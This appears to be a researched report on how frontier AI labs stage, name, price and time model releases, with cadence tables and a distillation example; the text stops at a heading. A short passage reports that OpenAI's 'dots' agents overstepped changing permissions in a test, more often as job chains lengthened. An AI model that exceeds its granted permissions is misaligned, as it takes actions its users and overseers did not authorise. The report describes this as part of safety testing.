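# How frontier AI labs structure and time model releases

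## The stages of a model's life and what counts as a release

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. These labs mostly sell access to large language models, which are programs trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks using other programs. What a model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. People use a model through an app or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. API customers pay by the token, which is a word or part of one.

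The labs replace these models every few months, and sometimes after a few weeks, so customers have to plan for the changes. Governments and safety researchers watch launches because a more capable model may also be better at breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon. Outsiders also try to judge the pace of AI progress from launch dates. But a launch comes late in a model's life, and the companies do not all mean the same thing by it.

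### From pretraining to retirement

A model's life begins with pretraining, in which the lab feeds a new network an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave like an assistant. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and labs seldom publish when one starts or ends.

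The nearest public clue to the timing of pretraining is the training-data cut-off, the date of the newest material in the training set. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cut-off of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026, a gap of four to five months. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was about three months, from June to September. Neither gap measures the pretraining run, because a lab can start a run before the last data arrive and add newer data afterwards.

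Post-training is all the training a base model receives after pretraining. The lab trains the model on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A lab can post-train the same base model several times and release several models from it, so it can repeat post-training far more often than pretraining. Google has released two versions of a model about three weeks apart, though work on the later one may well have started before the earlier one came out.

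During training, the lab saves and tests snapshots, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots and bases its final risk judgement on the release candidates and the trend during training, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

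Before customers see a model, the lab's own staff usually use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs of strong abilities worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar precautions for that model, which launched on 3 September. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, and it restricted the model at first, then let staff use it more widely as a coding agent.

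Some models stop at this stage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it.

Safety testing overlaps with post-training and internal use. The best-documented part of it is the time that outside testers get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists periods ranging from three working days, which the British government's AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, to about three weeks, which the evaluation group METR spent on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. miclchen gathered these figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The list covers only launches whose developers or testers disclosed a duration, so the typical period could be shorter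 or longer.

A lab may then restrict access to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Nine weeks after announcing that model, Anthropic put another of the same class on general sale. The restricted stage has no fixed length, and a model can stay in it permanently.

General availability is the point at which any customer may use the model, but the product can still change afterward. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID (the string software uses to request a particular model) points to the same weights for as long as the ID exists. For some earlier models Anthropic also accepts aliases, and its *Models overview* of September 2025 explained that an alias moves to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Software that calls an alias can therefore switch models without the customer changing any code. OpenAI's models can also change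 after launch while keeping the same name. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of them, and in 2025 it updated GPT-4o without giving it a new name.

Retirement is the last stage of a model's life, and Anthropic announces it in steps. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, an active model becomes "legacy" when it stops receiving updates, then "deprecated" when Anthropic names a replacement and sets a retirement date, and finally "retired", after which requests to it fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice. Fable 5 became a legacy model within months of its launch, but Anthropic has promised not to retire it before 9 June 2027. Cloud companies that run Claude on their own platforms set their own schedules, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another. Anthropic has committed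 to preserving the weights of publicly released models after retirement, according to the community site endoflife.date.

### The dates a model carries

Four of these moments matter when someone tries to read progress from the calendar, and outsiders learn them very unevenly.

| Date | How outsiders learn it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Rarely; the data cut-off is a loose hint | Claude Fable 5: data cut-off January 2026 |
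| First internal deployment | Occasionally, from a system card | Claude Mythos Preview: 24 February 2026 |
| First outside access | From the announcement, though chosen users may start earlier | Claude Mythos Preview: 7 April 2026 at the latest |
| General availability | Almost always, from the launch post or product page | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 13 August 2026 |

General availability is the date the public can count on, but even then the exact day may not be given. Anthropic (2026) gives only the month of release for each model in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub. Its model IDs used to include a full date, but this was the date of the snapshot, not the launch. The ID of Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, contains the date 19 February 2025, five days before Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation.

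It is hard to establish when people outside a lab first get access to a model. gentic.news argues that customers had Mythos Preview weeks before 7 April. It cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which says the company deployed the model internally and then released it to a small set of external customers through a limited research programme. The passage gives the order of events but no dates, so it cannot settle the question alone. Still, outsiders often have access before launch. Fable 5 had early-access customers, whose feedback Anthropic printed in its launch post, and outside evaluators routinely work with models before launch. If any outside access counted as a release, almost every release would have an unknown date.

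### What counts as a release

A new product name is the simplest definition of a release, but it fails because one model can be sold under two names. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users at the same time, and calls them "two configurations" of a single model with the same weights. They differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 runs with extra classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such handover, and that in those sessions the two products performed effectively the same.

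The distinction matters a lot to a security firm, because in Anthropic's tests the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. But the difference is in what Anthropic permits, and counting names would record two advances even though the lab had trained one model.

At the other extreme, one could count only new base models. Google's Flash line, its smaller and faster tier, is the awkward case for this definition. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for that version, refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for both the architecture and the training dataset, and credits the gains to "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". 3.6 Flash is based on 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026), which is based on 3 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, 2026), which was an offshoot of Gemini 3 Pro (Google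 DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, 2025).

None of this proves that the base model stayed the same, since "based on" can cover substantial retraining. But the knowledge cut-offs also suggest that it did. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 for 3.7 Flash, the same as for 3.6, and adds that in some domains the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. This pattern would be expected if Google had trained an older base model on newer data. A new base model between July and August therefore seems unlikely.

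If only base models counted as releases, 3.7 Flash would probably not be one, and perhaps nothing in the Flash line since December 2025 would be. Users would find that odd. The score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 48.6% to 65.3% at an unchanged price, and the score on Terminal-bench 3.0, which tests agents on general tasks, rose from 5.4% to 14.9%. Reading of complex charts got slightly worse. Google did not treat the update as trivial either. It gave 3.7 Flash its own frontier safety assessment, whereas it had judged 3.6 Flash mostly from the results of a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with some additional cybersecurity tests.

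There isn't always one release for each system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, came to cover three models and a product that contained no new model. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are separate models with clearly different test results. On 29 September it added another for "dots", always-on agents that work through a cloud computer and follow up with the user by chat, text message, email and Slack. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already launched.

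Dots are harder to classify than this suggests, because OpenAI handled them much like a model launch. It tested the agents separately, wrote an internal safeguards report, and submitted the launch to its Safety Advisory Group and leadership for a decision. It had reason to do so. In a test where an agent had to keep track of changing permissions over a chain of jobs, doubling the number of jobs in the middle from five to ten raised the share of runs with moderate overstepping from 8.6% to 19.7%, though OpenAI found no severe breaches. A product can thus bring new risks while the weights stay the same, so dots belong in a count of safety decisions but not in a count of models.

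A definition that fits these cases depends on the weights and on who can use them. A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use a newly trained version for their own purposes, not only to test it for the developer. A version counts as newly trained even if only its post-training is new.

The rest of this report counts releases on that basis. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one release offered as two products. Gemini 3.7 Flash is one release. GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna are three, and dots do not add to the count. Mythos Preview counts as a release, though only to a restricted group, while Anthropic's Model 2 has not been released. Loosening a classifier does not change the count, nor does restoring a model after suspending access to it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This report dates each release to the first day of announced outside access and notes general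 availability separately if it comes later.

An update that a lab ships without a new name can meet the definition of a release and still leave no dated trace. Some named versions are nearly as hard to classify. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its models together, listed 19 Claude models by order of release, with Claude 1.0 and 1.3 combined into a single entry. A separate inventory in the same report also included assorted fine-tuned models and Claude Gov, which has extra post-training for national-security work and serves only users with security clearance. Totals from different sources are therefore hard to compare, and any count based on public launches is best treated as a minimum. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and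 May 2026, but a stricter or looser definition of "release" would change that number considerably.

### Reading a version number

Within one company and one tier, a higher version number normally means a later model that the developer offers as the successor, but it doesn't reliably indicate much else.

Version numbers do not show the order of launches across tiers or rank models by ability. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash before it had delivered Gemini 3.5 Pro, a promised update to the larger model (Axios, *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*, 2026). Anthropic found Claude Haiku 5.5 less capable than Claude Opus 5 on most of its tests, because Haiku is the small tier and Opus a larger one. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as a striking leap over Opus 4.6, had no number.

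The size of the change in version number is also a poor guide to how much a model improved. OpenAI saw no clear improvement in cybersecurity ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, although the name marks a new generation. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks, GPT-6 Sol's best score was 22.1%, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used many more tokens. Gemini's move from 3.6 to 3.7 brought the much larger coding gains described above. The tests measure different skills, so these results don't show which company improved more, but they do show that labs choose version numbers for their own reasons. One reason may be to keep the names in a model family in line. Anthropic's baseline for Haiku 5.5, for example, was Haiku 4.5.

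A version number may also stay the same when the model changes. Anthropic's February list has both "Claude Sonnet 3.5" and "Claude Sonnet 3.5 (New)", which a reader could tell apart only by the bracket or the date in the ID. The name doesn't show whether a release has a new base model, which is the most important question in judging progress. The model card sometimes helps, as with the Flash line, where the developer names the predecessor it built on.

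## Model families arranged by size and price

Many model names include a label besides the version number, such as Haiku, Sol or Flash, that marks the model's place in a family. A family is a group of models that a developer sells under one name or generation and that differ in size, price and ability. Each level of size and price is called a tier. A customer can use a low tier to sort a million short emails, or pay for the top tier to do a week of engineering work.

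Size means the number of weights, which the labs do not publish for these models. OpenAI comes closest to doing so in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which calls two members of that family "smaller". Anthropic disclosed neither the parameter count nor the training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Outsiders mostly infer size from price and speed. This is reasonable when comparing models in one family at one time, because a larger network needs more computation for every token, but it is unreliable over several years. The top Opus price fell from $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens to $4 and $20, according to ClaudeFast's *Every Claude Model*, which could reflect a smaller network, better chips or a lower profit margin.

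### What looks like a tier but isn't one

Reasoning effort is a setting on a single model that controls how much it thinks before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels, from low to max. The weights and the price per token stay the same, but higher settings produce more hidden reasoning. Developers usually charge for that reasoning at the output rate, as the cost-management company CloudZero warns Gemini customers, so the answer costs more.

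A comparison of two tiers means little unless it gives the effort level of each, since even the default levels differ. Anthropic sets Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 to high by default, and Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to medium.

A lab can also offer extra speed as a setting on a single model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a "fast mode" runs the model up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price.

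A specialised variant is a version of a model adapted to one kind of work. OpenAI has "Astra for Law", which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes as configured for lawyers. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI trained the model further or only gave it different instructions and tools. Google sells Gemini 4 Neon Cyber for security work at the same price as ordinary Neon, according to Google Cloud.

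Versions with different safeguards can also share a price. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two configurations of one model described earlier, cost the same and have the same specifications. Google's "Cyber Permissive" versions of two Gemini 4 models are probably another example, judging by the name.

### The line-ups in December 2026

Anthropic has four tiers. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet, Opus and the Mythos class, whose generally available member is Fable 5.2. Anthropic advises most customers to start with Opus 5.5 and move up to Fable only for demanding reasoning or very long tasks. Fable costs twice as much as Opus, which costs twice as much as Sonnet. Sonnet costs twenty times Haiku's starting price, which rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens, according to ClaudeFast. All four models accept up to a million tokens of context, the material a model can take into account at once. As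 recently as the start of September, Haiku 4.5 accepted only 200,000.

OpenAI's names have moved between levels. Sol was the flagship in July but a mid-priced model in November. In GPT-5.6, Sol was at the top, Terra was the cheaper option and Luna was the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI put all three in the same risk category for cyber and biological misuse. GPT-6 then added Astra above Sol, which moved Sol to the middle of the family, and OpenAI's price list for that generation had no Terra. GPT-6.2 has so far brought a new Astra and a new Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

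Google is selling two generations side by side. In the Gemini 3 generation, the Flash tier has reached version 3.8, while the larger Pro tier is still at 3.1. Flash-Lite sits below both. The Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements, but their prices don't follow the order of the periodic table. Gemini 4 Neon is cheaper than Gemini 4 Carbon, although neon is the heavier element. *Google Gemini 4 are patru modele AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, complains that the names give customers little idea of what each model is for.

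The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens on 5 December 2026, for requests short enough to avoid surcharges.

| Model | Input | Output | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Hardest reasoning, very long tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Long coding and office tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | Balance of speed and ability |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | Sorting and extracting in bulk |
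| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | Hardest projects |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | Everyday work |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | High volume at low cost |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | Difficult projects and deep research |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | Complex coding and professional work |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | Demanding everyday work |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | Fast agents and routine requests |
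| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | $2 | $12 | Older large model |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | Fast, cheap general use |

Anthropic and OpenAI charge identical prices at three levels, which suggests that each considers the other's prices when setting its own. Google's prices have been less stable. Through 30 November it gave customers half their spending on Carbon and Argon back as credits, so for Neon's first twelve days it cost more than Carbon, the model above it. The Flash price in the table is also temporary and doubles on 1 January 2027 to $1.50 and $7.50, the same as Hydrogen's.

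### How a lab makes a smaller model

The simplest way to make a smaller model is to pretrain it from scratch. The lab trains a network with fewer weights on much the same text as the large model, then post-trains it separately. Each training step takes less compute, so the lab can train the small network on a great deal of data. But the network learns only from the text and gets no direct benefit from the larger model.

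Distillation supplies that benefit. The lab trains the small model, called the student, to imitate a large one, called the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the standard version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Applied to a language model, it works like this:

1. The lab runs a passage through the teacher and records the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token.
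2. The student processes the same passage and produces its own probabilities.
3. A formula called the loss measures how far the student is from both the real next token and the teacher's probabilities.
4. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of passages.

The loss for one token is:

L = (1 − α) × [−ln q(y)] + α × T² × Σ p_T(i) × ln[p_T(i) / q_T(i)]

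Here y is the actual next token, q is the student's probabilities and p is the teacher's. The sum runs over every possible token i. The weight on the teacher is α, which is between 0 and 1. The subscript T means that both models' raw scores are divided by the "temperature" T before they become probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and the factor T² stops the teacher's influence from shrinking as T rises.

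Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the", the real next word is "mat", and only three words are possible. The teacher gives "mat" 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "moon" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The loss on the text is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. At T = 1, the loss against the teacher is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.099. With α = 0.5, the total is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.099, or about 0.396.

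Training on the text alone lowers the student's score for each wrong word in proportion to the probability the student gave it, so "sofa" and "moon" are both pushed down by 0.25. Training on the teacher's probabilities adjusts each score in proportion to the gap between the two models, which is 0.05 for "sofa" and 0.15 for "moon". The student therefore learns from a single sentence that a cat is more likely to sit on a sofa than on the moon. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely words count for more.

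In a looser form of distillation, the lab trains the student on the teacher's written answers instead of its probabilities. This suits post-training, and it can be used on a small model that the lab pretrained separately, so labs often combine the two methods.

Labs have sometimes said publicly whether they used a larger model to train a smaller one. Google wrote in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 that it distilled the Flash model from the larger Pro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a January 2025 essay that a larger model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both statements concern models that are now old.

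Much less information is available about the 2026 families. OpenAI describes the training of Sol, Terra and Luna together, in general terms, and gives no separate method for the smaller two. For Gemini 4, the Indian education site Jagran Josh reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) that Google adapted Neon directly from Carbon. "Adapted" could mean distillation, removing part of Carbon's network, or more post-training of the same weights.

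Knowledge cut-offs don't show whether one model was distilled from another either. In the summer, Anthropic gave January 2026 for both Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, but May 2026 for Opus 5. The shared date would fit Sonnet being distilled from Fable, or equally well Anthropic pretraining the two separately on the same data. Distillation is probably widespread, since a lab that already has a strong teacher model can do it cheaply, but whether any particular current model was distilled is a guess.

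### Which member comes first

OpenAI launched the whole GPT-5.6 family together on 9 July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol, Terra and Luna 59, 55 and 51 points on its Intelligence Index, an average over many tests, with each at maximum effort. Terra cost about 50% less per task than Sol, and Luna about 80% less. A joint launch lets customers choose among the tiers at once and the developer document them in a single system card. The likely drawback is that the first model ready has to wait for the others.

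With GPT-6, OpenAI released the largest model first. Astra came out on 3 September, and Sol and Luna followed on 22 September at half the price of the GPT-5.6 tiers they replaced, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud-computing company. This order makes sense if the large model is used to train the smaller ones, because it has to exist first. It also means that customers who want the new generation must pay the top price for a few weeks. Neither motive is on record for GPT-6.

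Google has done the opposite with Gemini 3. It released 3.7 Flash on 13 August while customers were still waiting for 3.5 Pro, and in December the newest Pro on its price list was still 3.1. Google may have released Flash first simply because a smaller model is cheaper to train and to serve to its very large user base. Flash had also replaced Pro for some work. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 25% less than 3.1 Pro and beat it on coding tests, according to CloudZero.

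Gemini 4 fits none of these patterns neatly. Google presented Argon on 30 September and opened it to everyone on 13 October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced this step as access to "our latest frontier model". Carbon reached a wider public on 10 November, Hydrogen followed on 12 November, and Neon on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called Hydrogen a "daily driver" for agents.

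A lab can finish a large model first but release it after its smaller ones. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI had delayed Astra earlier that year because of its hacking ability.

### What a long task costs on two tiers

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of running an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. At each step, the agent's software resends the whole history so far, including the instructions, the files and the results of earlier steps. Developers offer prompt caching to reduce the cost of this repetition. The customer pays a little extra to store text the first time (a cache write) and much less each time the model reuses it (a cache read).

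Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page gives these prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Opus 5.5 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |

A coding agent that needs 200 steps might start with 40,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a step and reaches 438,000 by the last one. The customer pays to store each of those 438,000 tokens in the cache once. The model also rereads the earlier history from the cache at every step, which adds up to about 47.4 million tokens of cache reads, and it writes 100,000 tokens of output in total.

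| | Cache writes | Cache reads | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $4.38 | $9.47 | $4.00 | $17.85 |
| Opus 5.5 | $2.19 | $9.47 | $2.00 | $13.66 |

Opus has half the list price of Fable, but the job costs only 23% less on Opus because cache reads cost the same on both models and make up most of the bill. Without caching, the job would cost about $386 on Fable and $193 on Opus.

If Opus made a few more mistakes and needed 240 steps instead of 200, it would lose its remaining saving and cost about $18.28, more than Fable. For a short task with little history, Opus would cost close to half as much as Fable. Real agents also trim or summarise their history, which would lower the cost of both models.

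Prices for this kind of work have been falling quickly. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper on both. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Anthropic had already cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% when it launched 5.1.

A model's list price, its developer's cost claim and its measured cost can differ widely, as they do for Google's Neon. Neon's list price is 25% below Carbon's standard price. News reports differ on Google's own claim. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reports that Neon is "60% cheaper", while Jagran Josh reports that it runs at 60% of the cost, which is a 40% saving. Jagran Josh also cites independent tests at default settings, which found that Neon cut spending per task by about 32%.

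### When a cheaper tier catches an older flagship

Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points on its Intelligence Index when the model launched on 17 November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI had released 75 days earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

Most of that saving could come from prices alone. Sol's input and output prices are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's were, and its cached input price is a tenth, at $0.10 per million tokens, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), against $1. If both models used the same number of tokens, Sol would cost between 10% and 20% as much, depending on how much of the input was cached. So Sol could cost 15% as much without using fewer tokens. The advance is that OpenAI can now sell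 a model at that price that scores as well as GPT-6 Astra.

The gap had been closing in steps. In late September, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.1 Sol within one point of Astra, at $0.72 per task against Astra's $3.26. GPT-6 Sol had cost $1.05 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol $1.99.

GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's overall score but trails it by 5 points on the firm's separate Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.1 Sol was already 2 points behind Astra on that index, and GPT-6.2 Sol lost another 3, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. A software team that moved from Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol might well notice the difference.

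At Anthropic, a cheaper model overtook a more expensive one even faster. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, and Opus 5.5, from the tier below, came out later that month at 40% of the price. In the comparison Anthropic published alongside Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on almost every test. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. Google's Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for the more expensive Carbon.

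A tier is a position in a developer's current price list. Tiers rank models released at the same time fairly well, but they rank models released even a few weeks apart poorly.

### How older members leave the family

A lab has little reason to keep selling a model once a newer or cheaper one does the same job. But customers may have built software around the old model, so labs usually remove it in stages, often from the consumer app first. When Google launched Neon, it removed Argon from the Gemini app's model menu, seven weeks after first presenting Argon. Google Cloud still sells Argon to developers, now without the launch discount. According to Mint, Google also announced at the Neon launch that it would discontinue Gemini 3.1 Pro, which remains on the developer price list.

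A lab can replace a model long before removing it. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, at the same input and output prices and with a bigger discount on cached text, so customers had almost no reason to stay with the older version.

Anthropic leaves its older models at their old prices. It still lists Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75, nearly four times the price of the far more capable Opus 5.5. Fable 5 still costs $10 and $50, against $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. These prices push customers to switch before a retirement date forces them to, and anyone who must keep an old model, perhaps to reproduce earlier results, pays extra.

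Some old models stay available because newer ones rely on them. Anthropic still normally sends Fable's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and it sends the flagged biology requests to Opus 5. It would have to choose a replacement before retiring either model.

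## How release cadence is measured and what the record shows

Release cadence is how often a developer releases models, usually given as the median number of days between consecutive releases. The definition leaves open which releases count, and people who write about the pace of AI often count different ones without saying so.

The broadest measure is the number of releases per month, at one lab or across many. It shows how much work new models create for the people who test, buy or regulate them. The count can include many kinds of model. Google's dated log of API changes (Google, 2026) lists a dozen models released between 13 August and 13 October, but only three were general-purpose text models. The rest produced speech, transcripts, music, pictures or video.

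The time between successive models in one tier at one lab is a narrower measure. Someone who always uses Claude Opus waits for the next Opus, no matter how many other models Anthropic releases in the meantime.

A third measure is the time between frontier steps, which are releases that raise the best publicly available score by a stated margin. It comes closest to measuring progress because it excludes launches that fall short of the best existing model.

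These measures can give conflicting results in the same week. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers a period in July when four companies launched strong models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Four of the ten highest-scoring models on the firm's index were then no more than nine days old. But Claude Fable 5 stayed in first place, which it had held since 9 June, so there was no frontier step. Its lead shrank from four points to one.

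### The dates at three labs

The table lists each lab's numbered general-purpose models by tier, including previews. The Anthropic dates come mostly from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Most of the OpenAI dates up to June 2026 come from a data table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Lab and tier | Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos class (public) | Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026; 5.1, 1 Sep; 5.2, 9 Nov | 84, 69 |
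| Anthropic, Opus | 4, 22 May 2025; 4.1, 5 Aug; 4.5, 24 Nov; 4.6, 5 Feb 2026; 4.7, 16 Apr; 4.8, 28 May; 5, 24 Jul; 5.5, 22 Sep | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | 3.7, 24 Feb 2025; 4, 22 May; 4.5, 29 Sep; 4.6, 17 Feb 2026; 5, 30 Jun; 5.5, 28 Sep | 87, 130, 141, 133, 90 |
| Anthropic, Haiku | 4.5, 15 Oct 2025; 5.5, 7 Oct 2026 | 357 |
| OpenAI, top model | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025; 5.1, 13 Nov; 5.2, 11 Dec; 5.4, 5 Mar 2026; 5.5, 23 Apr; 5.6 Sol, 9 Jul; 6 Astra, 3 Sep; 6.2 Astra, 17 Nov | 98, 28, 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 |
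| OpenAI, cheapest model | GPT-5 nano, 7 Aug 2025; 5.4 nano, 17 Mar 2026; 5.6 Luna, 9 Jul; 6 Luna, 22 Sep | 222, 114, 75 |
| Google, Pro | 2.5, 25 Mar 2025; 3, 18 Nov; 3.1, 19 Feb 2026 | 238, 93 |
| Google, Flash | 2.5, 17 Apr 2025; 3, 17 Dec; 3.5, 19 May 2026; 3.6, 21 Jul; 3.7, 13 Aug; 3.8, 2 Sep | 244, 153, 63, 23, 20 |
| Google, Gemini 4 | Argon, 13 Oct 2026; Carbon, 10 Nov; Hydrogen, 12 Nov; Neon, 18 Nov | Different tiers |

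OpenAI's top line starts with GPT-5 because OpenAI had no single line before it. According to 9to5Mac, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several separate reasoning models as the default in ChatGPT.

Opus shows the clearest speedup of any tier. The gaps between its releases averaged 93 days in 2025 (two gaps) and 57 days in 2026 (four gaps). The gaps between releases of OpenAI's cheapest models also shrank each time, but there are only three of them. OpenAI has released a new top model about every ten weeks since August 2025, with a lot of variation and no trend. Sonnet releases slowed down and then returned to their original pace.

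Google's Flash line appears to have sped up the most in the table, with the gap between releases falling from 244 days to 20, but by 5 December Google had gone 94 days without a new Flash. A list of past gaps leaves out the one still open, so it makes a tier look fast just after a burst of releases. Gemini 4 Hydrogen may be Flash's successor, since it costs the same as Flash will from January, and in that case the latest gap is 71 days. The Pro line has the same problem on a larger scale, as Google has released no new Pro since February, unless Argon or Carbon counts as one.

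Small choices about which releases to count change these numbers a lot. The table leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding version that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Adding it splits the 84-day gap into 56 and 28 days and lowers the median for OpenAI's top line from 75 days to 56. Google also updated 2.5 Flash in September 2025 without giving it a new version number, and counting that update would split the 244-day gap into 161 and 83 days.

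Whether to count previews as releases matters most for Google, which shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview after 111 days and still sells 3.1 Pro as a preview. A count of only generally available models would include no Pro model from the Gemini 3 generation, and no general-purpose Gemini 3 model of any size before 7 May 2026.

### How pooling tiers shortens the gaps

Anthropic released its three public Mythos-class models over 153 days, from 9 June to 9 November 2026, and launched one Opus model in each of the two gaps between them. Counting those two models as well halves the average gap between releases, although neither line has sped up. Including Sonnet and Haiku nearly halves it again.

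| Anthropic models counted, 9 June to 9 November | Releases | Average gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos class only | 3 | 76.5 days | 76.5 days |
| Mythos class and Opus | 5 | 38 days | 42 days |
| All tiers | 8 | 22 days | 21 days |

Pooling Mythos-class and Opus models is reasonable for some purposes. A company that always buys the best Claude it can afford may well switch between them, since a new Opus can outperform an older Fable. But someone tracking how fast Anthropic improves a given kind of model should keep the two separate.

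A new model tier also explains much of the growth in Anthropic's yearly total. Anthropic released seven models in 2025 and 13 in 2026 up to 5 December, including the restricted Mythos Preview. Four of the six extra releases belong to the Mythos class, which did not exist in 2025, and the other two are Opus models. Sonnet had three releases in each year and Haiku had one.

### The published counts

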